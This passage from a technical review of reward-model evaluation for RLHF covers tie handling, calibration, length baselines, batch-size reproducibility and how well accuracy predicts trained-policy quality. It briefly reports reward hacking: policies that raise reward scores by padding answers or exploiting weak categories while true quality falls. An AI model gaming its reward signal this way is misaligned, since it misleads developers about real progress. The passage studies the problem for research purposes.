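A reward model that outputs a number with many decimal places rarely gives two responses the same score. Malik and colleagues found that generative models often produce ties when asked to rate responses from 1 to 10. Suppose such a model ties on 30% of pairs and is right on 70% of the rest. Its accuracy is 49% if ties count as errors, 64% if they count as half right, and 70% if the analyst excludes them.

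*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for testing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, counts ties as errors. Malik and colleagues give half credit when the right response ties for first with one other, a third when it ties with two, and a quarter when it ties with all three. Partial credit seems the fairest rule because it equals the average accuracy the model would get if ties were broken at random. Leaving ties out raises the accuracy of a model that gives equal scores to responses that are hard to rank.

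### Calibration

Accuracy doesn't measure whether a reward model's confidence is justified. A reward model is calibrated if the Bradley-Terry probabilities implied by its scores match how often annotators choose each response. Across comparisons where it gives one response a 70% chance of being preferred, annotators should choose that response about 70% of the time.

The usual measure is expected calibration error. The analyst sorts predictions into bins by probability, then compares the average prediction in each bin with the share that came true:

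$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\,\text{share that came true}_m - \text{average prediction}_m\right|.$$

Here *n*<sub>m</sub> is the number of predictions in bin *m*, and *n* is the total. If a model gives its choice a 90% chance on half the pairs and 60% on the other half, but annotators agree with 75% and 55% of those choices, the error is 10 percentage points. *RewardUQ* enters every pair twice, once in each order, because otherwise every prediction would be about the winning response in a data set that always lists the preferred response first.

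Good calibration isn't enough, since a model that gives every response an even chance is perfectly calibrated but useless. Accuracy and calibration often improve together, though. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports three models with RewardBench accuracies of 69.6%, 81.0% and 90.9%, and calibration errors of 26.7, 10.6 and 5.2 points, respectively.

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, tested many more models, the Bradley-Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They left out the Ties subject and used the Plackett-Luce model to turn each set of four scores into probabilities. Better-calibrated models tended to have higher overall accuracy, but the calibration and accuracy rankings did not match exactly. The link was strongest for Focus and Safety and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. Thies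 and colleagues suggest that quality varies more gradually in Focus and Safety, whereas one small slip can make a mathematical answer wrong.

RewardBench 2 mostly labels responses right or wrong, so these results don't show whether a model's confidence matches the share of people who prefer each response. A developer needs human comparisons to test this calibration, and can often improve it after training by rescaling the scores, which leaves accuracy unchanged.

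The scale of a model's scores also affects measures of how serious its errors are. Afsharrad and colleagues found that when an ordinary Bradley-Terry model made a mistake on RewardBench, it scored the wrong response 3.83 higher on average. For their own model, trained on strength ratings, the average was 0.50. If score differences are read as log-odds, these averages correspond to a 98% and a 62% chance that the wrong response is preferred. But if their model's scores are closer together in general, its errors will look smaller too. A fair comparison would include the score differences on pairs that each model got right.

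### Baselines that ignore the content

A rule that always picks the longer response shows how much of its accuracy a reward model could get from length alone. The rule's accuracy varies a good deal between test sets. In a 2026 analysis of Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, it was right on 52.9% of pairs, while a baseline that judges by length matched 59.8% of the votes on difficult prompts in PPE.

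A reward model can beat the length rule and still rely on length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports accuracy separately for pairs in which the preferred response is longer and pairs in which it is shorter. The length rule scores 100% on the first group and 0% on the second. If the preferred response is longer in 60% of pairs, a model that scores 80% on those pairs and 45% on the others scores 66% overall, the same as a model that scores 66% on both. The first model is a poor choice for training a policy, because the policy could raise its score by padding its answers.

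Some gap between the groups may be legitimate, because people sometimes want more detail. A developer can remove the advantage of length from the test set with a method that Hou and colleagues used on their training data. They grouped pairs by difference in response length, then balanced each group so that the longer response won half the time. The length rule scores 50% on a test set balanced this way.

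Other simple rules are worth testing, such as picking the response with more bullet points or always picking the response from the stronger of two language models.

### When the same model gets different scores

The same reward model can get a different accuracy on the same data when the batch size (the number of texts the computer processes at once) changes. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a user whose model scored 42.9% at a batch size of 1, 47.6% at 2 and 48.0% at 3.

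The investigation found several causes. The user had formatted the conversations with the wrong template. The software also pads short texts in a batch and may cut long ones, and in some models this removed the final marker, where the model produces its score. Low-precision arithmetic added small rounding errors. In one type of model, the batch calculation was faulty, and five copies of the same text in one batch received scores from −1.98 to −2.74.

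With the correct template and changes to truncation and padding, the user's model scored between 45.2% and 46.1%. A much stronger model's score still moved from 76.4% to 77.6% as the batch size changed. According to Interconnects, an error of 1–3% is unavoidable on most results. Many gaps between competing reward models are no larger than that, so developers should score competing models with the same software and settings, and publish those settings with the result.

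### A worked report

The following imaginary report describes the reward model from the start of this section. The test set has 1,000 comparisons, each with a different prompt and one annotator's forced choice. A second annotator judged a random 500 of the comparisons without seeing the first annotator's choices.

| First annotator's rating | Comparisons | Accuracy | 95% interval | Agreement with second annotator |
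|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 200 | 81% | 75–86% | 84% |
| Better | 300 | 68% | 62–73% | 70% |
| Slightly better | 300 | 60% | 54–65% | 62% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 200 | 52% | 45–59% | 58% |
| All | 1,000 | 65% | 62–68% | 68% |

- **Ceiling:** between 68% and 80%, calculated from the overall agreement rate, or between 64% and 83% after allowing for sampling error.
- **Previous reward model:** 63% on the same comparisons. The models differed on 100 pairs, and the new one won 60.
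- **Length:** picking the longer response scores 56%. The reward model scores 71% where the preferred response is longer and 57% where it is shorter.
- **Calibration:** when the model gave its choice a probability above 80%, annotators agreed 74% of the time.
- **Repeat runs:** 64.8% to 65.1% across three batch sizes, with no equal scores.

The report would also state where the prompts and responses came from, how the developer split the data and which comparisons it excluded.

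The model could gain between 3 and 15 points before reaching the ceiling, ignoring sampling error. It is overconfident and probably relies somewhat on length, and its advantage over the previous model is uncertain. Readers couldn't have learned any of this from the 65% alone. The report gives a ceiling only for the whole set because the formula assumes that the two annotators are interchangeable, which isn't true within a row, where the first annotator's rating determined which pairs were included.

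### Scores that are too high

If this model had scored 90%, the developer should have checked for mistakes, such as leaked test items or an error in the scoring procedure, before trying to explain its success.

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) tested whether small classifiers could predict human preferences from a language model's internal activity as the model read the responses in Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. The paper's first version reported 95.2% accuracy for one classifier, which Kirin later corrected. For that accuracy to be possible, annotators would have to agree with one another at least 91% of the time. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

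The classifier read both responses together. Their order was random in training, but in the test the preferred response always came first. When Kirin repeated the test, accuracy was 94.9% in that order and 19.2% with the responses swapped. On 75.8% of pairs, the classifier favoured whichever response came first. Averaging each pair's scores over both orders gave an accuracy of 64.7%.

The first version had included a check for this problem, but the check could not detect a constant bonus for the first response. It swapped the responses in 100 pairs and found a correlation of −0.94 between the scores before and after the swap, which shows only that the classifier responded to the content.

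A simpler classifier's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 61.5% once Kirin stopped testing it on material derived from its own training pairs. Implausibly low scores are also suspect. A third classifier had scored 21.75%, far below chance, because of a similar mistake in splitting the data. The paper's second version cut long conversations at the end, which removed the responses being compared and made 7.7% of pairs identical. Because equal scores counted as errors, this helped lower the simpler classifier's accuracy by four to five points.

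## Whether a more accurate reward model produces a better language model

Developers can test Meta's claim directly by training one policy several times from the same starting point, with a different reward model each time, and checking whether the more accurate reward models produced better policies. Touvron and colleagues did not run this test for Llama 2, although their claim applies only with "everything else being equal".

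*EnGRICH* describes a design that does keep everything else equal. Four training runs share the same prompts, starting policy, settings and generation budget, and the reward models stay fixed throughout. But four runs are too few to estimate a correlation, and adding more takes a lot of compute. Malik and colleagues trained 17 policies to test RewardBench 2, and each run took two days on 16 GPUs.

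### Selecting responses and training on them

Nobody has a formula for people's true preferences, so Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) simulated them in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. Each model in turn served as the gold reward model, which stands in for true human preference, while the other nine were candidates. This gave 90 combinations of gold model and candidate. Flipping labels also let them control how much the models' training data differed. For example, if they flipped 5% of one model's labels and 15% of another's, the two sets disagreed on 10% of labels.

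A candidate's accuracy was its rate of agreement with the gold model on RewardBench's pairs. Annotator disagreement played no part, so a perfect score was possible. To measure the policies, Wen and colleagues compared the improvement from training with the candidate to the improvement from training with the gold model itself:

$$\text{policy quality} = \frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}.$$

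*J* is the average score that the gold model gives a policy's responses. The starting policy is π<sub>0</sub>, the policy trained with the candidate is π, and the one trained with the gold model is π*. If training with the gold model raises the average score from 1 to 3 and training with the candidate raises it to 2.5, training with the candidate produces 75% of the improvement that training with the gold model does.

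The Spearman correlation between accuracy and policy quality, which compares only their rankings, was 0.75 for best-of-*n* and 0.61 for PPO. More accurate reward models therefore tended to produce better policies, but candidates with similar accuracy could produce quite different ones. Wen and colleagues also averaged the reciprocal rank of the policy produced by the most accurate candidate (1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on), which came to 0.63 for best-of-*n* and 0.52 for PPO. The average would have been 0.50 if the most accurate candidate had always produced the second-best policy.

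Malik and colleagues found a stronger link for best-of-*n*. They used Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model fine-tuned on example answers, to write 16 responses to each prompt from seven benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. Each of 113 reward models then picked one response per prompt. The average benchmark score of a reward model's picks had a correlation of 0.87 with its RewardBench 2 score. The researchers deliberately used a fairly weak model to write the responses, because stronger models got more of the 16 right, which made the picks less useful for comparing reward models.

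The same policy was then trained with PPO using each of 17 reward models. Before PPO, it averaged 54.1 on nine benchmark tasks. The table groups the results by how each reward model was related to the policy.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 score | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, with training prompts like those used in PPO | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
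| The same, but deliberately made poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, with different training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The three reward models in the last row had the highest RewardBench 2 scores and were the best at choosing responses. But PPO with them improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, compared with 5.4 to 6.6 for the nine in the first row, so choosing the most accurate of the 17 would have produced one of the worst policies.

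Best-of-*n* results are easier to predict from reward-model accuracy than PPO results are, because best-of-*n* leaves the policy unchanged. The reward model selects among ordinary responses, much as it does in an accuracy test. In PPO, the reward model's scores change the policy, so the reward model then has to score different responses.

### Matching the reward model and the test prompts to the policy

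Malik and colleagues attribute the poor PPO results of the Llama-based reward models to their lineage. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct descend from the same base model, but different developers fine-tuned them differently. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting policy. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to a model from their own policy's lineage, instead of using the high-scoring model itself.

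Only three of the reward models came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so the size of this effect is uncertain. The experiment also excluded reward models whose tokenizers differed from the policy's, because using them in PPO is complicated, so lineage could matter more or less for those models.

The prompts used for the accuracy test can matter too. In Wen and colleagues' simulation, accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with best-of-*n* quality on mathematics, while accuracy on the other four kinds of prompt correlated at only 0.24 to 0.34. This advantage disappeared with PPO, where policy quality on mathematics correlated at 0.15 with accuracy on mathematics prompts and at 0.31 with accuracy on safety prompts. Wen and colleagues suggest that training on one kind of prompt affects the policy's answers to others.

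The researchers also had GPT-4o replace some of the test prompts with new ones from the same category, or reword them without changing their meaning. Rewording had little effect on the correlation for best-of-*n*, but the correlation for PPO kept falling as the share of altered prompts rose. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports a larger effect from the choice of prompts. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted policy improvement far worse than accuracy on the prompts used for training did.

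When Wen and colleagues replaced RewardBench's responses with ones from the policy they were about to optimize, the correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-*n* and rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO. This weakens the case for building a test set from the policy's responses, at least for reward models that differ only in how many training labels were flipped. The result might differ for reward models that favour particular styles or model families.

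### People's votes on the finished policies

Most of these experiments use benchmarks or another model to judge the policies, but Frick and colleagues used human judges. They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine reward models each scored all the responses. For each reward model, the highest-scoring response to a prompt became the preferred one, and another response, at a randomly drawn rank, became the rejected one.

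Frick and colleagues then trained a copy of the policy on each reward model's choices with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. Unlike PPO, DPO needs no reward model during training and learns from a fixed set of responses. Over six days, Arena users cast 12,190 votes comparing the resulting models and the original Llama model, which scored 1178.

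| Reward model | Accuracy on users' votes | Accuracy on correctness pairs | Trained policy's Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 60.6% | 61% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 56% | 1173 |
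| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 61% | 1172 |

The best and worst policies are 44 points apart, which on Arena's usual scale means users would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the original model, so training with those reward models brought no measurable benefit.

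Across the nine, the correlation with the Arena score is 0.71 for accuracy on users' votes and 0.60 for accuracy on correctness pairs. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their evaluations overall. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the users' verdicts, so choosing among these nine by RewardBench score would have been worse than choosing at random.

Frick and colleagues also used each reward model's choices to rank the 20 language models in their test set, then compared that ranking with the users' own. How closely the two rankings agreed had almost no correlation with the quality of the trained policies. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the models almost exactly as users did (Spearman correlation 0.95), but it matched only 56.6% of individual votes and did not improve the policy. A reward model can make many mistakes on individual pairs and still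 get the overall ranking right, because the mistakes average out.

This is the best evidence for Meta's claim because people judged both the test pairs and the finished policies. The setup also favoured a correlation, because seven-eighths of the training prompts came from the same collection of Arena conversations as the test votes, and Arena users also judged the trained policies. If users preferred long or heavily formatted answers and a reward model scored such answers higher, both its accuracy and its policy's Arena score would rise. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for style, the correlation with accuracy on votes fell slightly, while the correlation with accuracy on correctness pairs did not change.

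### How one or two reward models can decide a correlation

The two Athene reward models had the highest accuracy in Frick and colleagues' experiment, and the language models trained with them ranked first and second. The two reward models belong to the same family, so they probably share whatever made them good. Across the other seven reward models, the correlation between accuracy on votes and the trained language model's Arena score is only 0.28.

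A single reward model has the opposite effect in *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which seems to show that accuracy predicts very little. *R-Align* trained a Qwen3-8B policy with several generative reward models and averaged each result over eight benchmarks. That average had a correlation of 0.37 with reward-model accuracy on HelpSteer3, 0.38 with accuracy on RewardBench 2 and 0.22 with accuracy on PPE's votes.

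Two of the reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had accuracies of 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3 and were just as close on the other two test sets. But the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B earned higher and higher rewards as its benchmark results got worse.

Lai and colleagues then tested a stricter measure, the fidelity score. A reward model gets credit for a comparison only if it picks the right response and gives a sound reason. Gemini-3-Pro judges the reason by comparing it with a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B scored 30.6% and Qwen3-14B scored 44.5%. Fidelity scores correlated with policy quality at 0.95 on HelpSteer3, 0.92 on RewardBench 2 and 0.96 on PPE's votes.

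Much of the difference between the two measures comes from RRM-32B. Without it, the published averages for the other six policies give a correlation of 0.81 for HelpSteer3 accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity. The fidelity score was useful because it identified a bad reward model that accuracy had missed. But this is only one example, found by the researchers who designed the measure. Testing the fidelity score on new reward models would show whether it can find others.

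Ma and colleagues tested only six reward models in the downstream experiment for Personalized RewardBench. They used a very small policy (half a billion parameters) and had a language model judge its answers against each user's rubric. The Spearman correlation between benchmark accuracy and policy quality was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Ranking the six models at random would produce a correlation at least that high about 33% of the time for best-of-16 and 25% for PPO.

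Ma and colleagues nevertheless call their benchmark a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy. They argue that the rankings are reliable because each accuracy figure comes from roughly 1,000 comparisons. More comparisons make each reward model's accuracy more precise, but the correlation is still computed from six reward models. They also report 0.93 for PPO on NDCG, a measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking. High NDCG values are less impressive than they look, because an older benchmark scored 0.66 with a Spearman correlation of only 0.03.

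The following table gives approximate confidence intervals, calculated as if each experiment's reward models were a random sample. It omits Wen and colleagues' results because their 90 combinations all come from the same ten reward models.

| Experiment | How the policy used the reward model | Reward models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
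| Malik and colleagues | PPO | 17 | 0.72 | 0.36 to 0.89 |
| Frick and colleagues, accuracy on votes | DPO | 9 | 0.71 | 0.08 to 0.93 |
| Lai and colleagues, accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Reinforcement learning | 7 | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| Ma and colleagues | PPO | 6 | 0.37 | −0.63 to 0.91 |
| Ma and colleagues | Best-of-16 | 6 | 0.26 | −0.70 to 0.88 |

The last four intervals overlap almost completely. Chance alone could explain the difference between Frick and colleagues' 0.71 and Lai and colleagues' 0.37, even though one appears to support Meta's claim and the other to contradict it.

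### A narrow range of accuracies

Correlations also depend on how much the reward models differ in accuracy, just as the correlation between reward scores and human preferences falls when a test keeps only similar pairs. If differences in accuracy change policy quality with a standard deviation of *s*, and unrelated factors change it with a standard deviation of *e*, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}.$$

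Suppose each extra point of reward-model accuracy improves the policy's score by one point, and other factors add variation to that score with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the reward models' accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation between accuracy and policy score is 0.89. If they have a standard deviation of 2 points, it is 0.37. Accuracy has the same effect in both cases, but in the second, other factors cause most of the variation in policy scores.

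Lai and colleagues' seven reward models all scored between 72.9% and 76.3% on HelpSteer3, while Malik and colleagues' 17 ranged from 6.1 to 72.9 on RewardBench 2. Because of this wider range, the second experiment would probably show a much higher correlation even if accuracy mattered equally in both.

Disagreement among annotators narrows the range further, because it lowers the accuracy ceiling and brings the scores of good and mediocre reward models closer together. The absence of such noise in their labels may be one reason Wen and colleagues found a fairly strong correlation.

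Measurements of the policies are noisy too. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on its reasoning models, reports that three models lost 0.9, 1.0 and 2.3 points on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark judged by a language model, after a stage of training on mathematics. NVIDIA attributes most of the changes on benchmarks outside mathematics and coding to variation in the evaluation and to its choice of checkpoint. If two policies differ by a point, a second evaluation might reverse their order.

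### Separating poor reward models from good ones

A developer may use an accuracy test to reject bad reward models or to find the best of several good ones. Both uses can be checked with Malik and colleagues' 17 PPO runs by recalculating the correlation without the worst reward models.

| Reward models included | Number | RewardBench 2 scores | Correlation with PPO result | Correlation with best-of-16 result |
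|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 6.1–72.9 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| All except the three deliberately poor ones | 14 | 49.8–72.9 | −0.72 | 0.66 |
| Only those matched to the policy in lineage and prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | −0.26 | 0.72 |

For PPO, the correlation of 0.72 comes entirely from the three poor reward models. Without them, the correlation is equally strong but negative, mainly because the Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and did badly in training. Among the nine matched reward models, the remaining correlation is weak and could easily be due to chance. For best-of-16, accuracy still helps rank the better reward models.

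The nine matched reward models' RewardBench 2 scores differed by 19 points, but the policies trained with them differed by only 1.2, so a narrow range of accuracies can't explain the result. Policy scores levelled off at about 60, close to the 60.3 that Tulu's developers had reached with DPO. The best policy scored 60.7 and was trained with the reward model that had the second-lowest RewardBench 2 score. Malik and colleagues note a similar finding by Ivison and colleagues in 2024, that reward models with different accuracies did about equally well in PPO.

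Any cutoff between 42.0 and 49.8 on RewardBench 2 would have separated the three poor reward models from the nine good ones. This was an easy test, because the researchers had trained the three poor ones on flipped preferences, and few developers would consider using such a model. The three Llama-based reward models would have passed the same cutoff, and RRM-32B would have passed a comparable one in Lai and colleagues' experiment. Measuring accuracy can reveal that a reward model has learned the wrong preferences, but a good score doesn't guarantee that the reward model will work in training.

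NVIDIA reached a similar view after comparing reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. *Nemotron-Cascade* says RewardBench is useful but doesn't always predict how well RLHF will go.

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that moderately accurate reward models produced better language models than highly accurate ones in question-answering experiments. If policy quality levels off as accuracy rises, as it did for Malik and colleagues, some experiments will show this pattern by chance, because a moderately accurate reward model is as likely to come first as the most accurate one. Several training runs with each reward model would show whether high accuracy does any harm. Even if it doesn't, extra accuracy above a certain level may bring little benefit in PPO.

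### Which comparisons predict policy quality best

Meta also claimed that accuracy on distinct pairs matters most. Wen and colleagues came closest to testing this. They ranked several responses to each prompt by gold score, then built test sets in which the preferred and rejected responses came from different parts of the ranking. For best-of-*n*, accuracy predicted policy quality best when the preferred response came from the middle of the ranking and the rejected one from lower down. For PPO, accuracy was most predictive when the preferred response came from near the top and the rejected one from the middle. Neither result supports testing mainly on the most distinct pairs, which pit the best responses against the worst.

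Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO improves the policy so much that most of its later responses would rank near the top of the original set. The reward model then has to rank good responses against each other, so its accuracy on poor ones matters less. In the simulation, at least, a developer who plans to use PPO would learn more from comparisons that include very good responses.

Average accuracy across subjects can hide a weakness that affects training. Frick and colleagues measured accuracy separately on hard prompts, easy prompts, coding, mathematics and other categories. Accuracy in a reward model's weaker categories predicted users' votes better than its average did, with a correlation of up to 0.80 compared with 0.77. They suggest that a policy can exploit any subject where the reward model judges badly. With only nine reward models, this difference is too small to mean much, but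 Frick and colleagues saw the same tendency with nearly every measure they tried.

Using more responses per prompt may also make accuracy a better predictor of policy quality. When Wen and colleagues used five responses instead of two, the correlation between the two rose from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-*n* and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Measures that compare full rankings reached 0.68 and 0.69. The gains from extra responses are small compared with the variation between test sets, which was about 0.04 for the two-response version. Expected calibration error had correlations with policy quality of only 0.17 for best-of-*n* and 0.06 for PPO.

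For the same total number of responses, more responses per prompt were generally better than more prompts, although the advantage shrank as the test set grew. But people have to compare those responses, and ranking five takes several judgments, while comparing two takes only one. When the researchers simulated noisy annotators and fixed the number of judgments, extra responses per prompt still helped for best-of-*n*, with quickly diminishing returns. They didn't help significantly for PPO, so a developer with a limited annotation budget has little reason to collect more than two responses per prompt for PPO.

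## Why reward models with equal accuracy train unequal language models

In *R-Align*, two reward models had nearly the same accuracy, but the policy trained with one kept improving during training while the policy trained with the other got worse. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart a reward model's scores are or which responses it misjudges, and both affect what a policy learns.

### Choosing high scores also selects errors

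A response can get a high score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Wen and colleagues analysed a simple version of this problem, in which a response's score is its true quality plus random noise. Quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, with variances σ<sub>q</sub>² and σ<sub>z</sub>². The share of the variation in scores that comes from quality is

$$d = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_z^2}.$$

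If *d* is 0.5, a response that scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point better than average, with the other point due to noise.

Accuracy depends only on *d*. For any two responses, the difference in scores equals the difference in quality plus noise, so the two differences have a correlation of √*d*. They can be pictured with a random point on a plane, where every direction from the origin is equally likely. The quality difference is positive on one side of a line through the origin. The score difference is positive on one side of another such line, tilted by an angle θ whose cosine is √*d*. The reward model orders the pair wrongly only if the point falls in one of the two wedges between the lines. The wedges cover 2θ of the full 2π, so

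$$\text{accuracy} = 1-\frac{\theta}{\pi} = \frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin\sqrt{d}}{\pi}.$$

Wen and colleagues left the relationship as an integral and solved it numerically, but this form is easy to invert, giving *d* as the square of sin(π(accuracy − ½)). In best-of-*n*, the highest of *n* scores lies a certain number of standard deviations above the average, and a share *d* of that lead is real. The resulting improvement is √*d* times what a perfect reward model would achieve.

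| Accuracy | Share of a high score that is real (*d*) | Best-of-*n* improvement, compared with a perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.21 | 45% |
| 75% | 0.50 | 71% |
| 90% | 0.90 | 95% |

These accuracies are measured against true quality. Accuracy against one annotator's labels is lower, because annotators vary too. Suppose they perceive each quality difference with normal error, and their perceived differences have a correlation of *h*. Then

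$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin h}{\pi}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin\sqrt{dh}}{\pi}.$$

With 68% agreement, *h* is 0.54, and an accuracy of 65% implies that *d* is about 0.38 instead of 0.21. A reward model with that accuracy can therefore be considerably more useful than the table suggests.

If reward models' errors were independent normal noise, two models with equal accuracy against true quality would be equally useful for best-of-*n*. True quality would also keep rising as selection became stricter, though more slowly than the scores. Wen and colleagues found that some candidates fell well off the expected curve. They also found that true quality hardly dropped under strict selection when the gold reward model was trained on unaltered labels, but fell noticeably for nearly every candidate when 15% of the gold model's training labels had been flipped.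 Some candidates in the second group had similar accuracy to those in the first. Independent normal noise cannot cause such a fall, so some of the errors must have followed a different pattern.

Rare, large errors are one possible reason. Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives one response in 1,000 an enormous score. Its accuracy on random pairs falls by no more than about 0.1 percentage points. Best-of-16 would pick such a response on 1.6% of prompts, but best-of-1,280, the number Wen and colleagues used, would pick one on 72%.

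A reward model's errors can also share a cause, such as a preference for long answers. In NVIDIA's comparison of reward models, a policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to earn higher scores by writing longer responses. With the 72-billion-parameter one, response length was much more stable, and the policy did better on chat and mathematics. *Nemotron-Cascade* concludes that a reward model's vulnerability to reward hacking matters more for RLHF than its RewardBench score.

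### Scores that barely differ

Policy-gradient training depends on how far each response scores above or below the policy's average. If a reward model gives three responses scores of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, it may have ranked them perfectly, but the training signal will be weak.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved how much this can slow training. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt. If *V* is the average variance at the start of training, the time needed to raise true quality by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

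$$V^{-1/3}.$$

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. Low variance makes the first updates small, and later updates provably can't grow quickly enough to make up for it.

Another result covers a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each possible response. For any such policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that improves it arbitrarily slowly and an almost completely inaccurate one that improves it fast. The inaccurate one scores one excellent response far above all the others. It can get nearly every other comparison wrong and still improve the policy fast, because the policy only needs to learn to write that response.

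To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that needs less compute than PPO. They used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the gold reward model and trained five reward models on its preferences, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy rather than from UltraFeedback, a collection of other models' responses. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by compressing the gold model's scores without changing their order.

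| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with 100% policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained with 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Trained with 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained with 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Trained with 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

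The compressed gold model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one of the trained reward models improved the policy more than the uncompressed gold model did, although the gold model's scores were the measure of success. After one pass, the improvement in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

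The negative correlations depend heavily on the compressed model, which nobody would build for practical use. The five trained reward models rank in exactly the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's responses, so we can't tell from them which of the two mattered. The evidence for variance comes mainly from the two gold versions, and it concerns the speed of improvement more than final quality. With the trained reward models, true quality levelled off sooner and could fall if training continued. Policies trained with the more accurate reward models typically changed less to reach a given quality.

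The effect remained after Razin and colleagues put all the reward models' scores on a common scale, and the table shows the variances after that step. A common scale equalizes the overall spread, but a reward model's scores can still vary mainly between prompts, or among responses that the policy rarely writes. Scaling up the scores did not change the pattern in preliminary runs either. Training estimates each update from a few sampled responses, and larger scores amplify the sampling noise along with the signal.

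Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses a stronger correction, dividing the scores by their standard deviation within each prompt's sample. This would restore score differences that had all shrunk by the same factor for a prompt, but it also enlarges meaningless differences between responses of equal quality.

High variance is not enough on its own. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models. The reward model RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own scores, but it was too inaccurate for true quality to rise as much. The best reward model depended on the policy, because a reward model may separate one policy's usual responses well and another's badly. This may partly explain why the Llama-based reward models did poorly with a Tulu policy in the RewardBench 2 experiment.

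Best-of-*n* avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. A perfectly accurate reward model is therefore always the best choice for it, however little the model's scores differ. This is another reason to expect accuracy to predict best-of-*n* results better than PPO results.

### Harmful, harmless and helpful mistakes

Accuracy also counts every misordered pair as equally bad. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* analyses which mistakes slow a policy's improvement.

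A reward model's most harmful mistake is to score a bad response above the best one, because the policy may learn to write the bad response. Giving a bad response a middling score is a smaller error, but if the policy often writes that response, training may make it even more common before the policy finds anything better.

Other mistakes have little effect on training. Suppose the policy's responses score 0 on average and the reward model gives a terrible response −0.5 when it should give it −1. Both scores are below average, so training makes the response less likely either way. An error on a response that the policy almost never generates also has little effect, at least until the policy changes enough to generate it.

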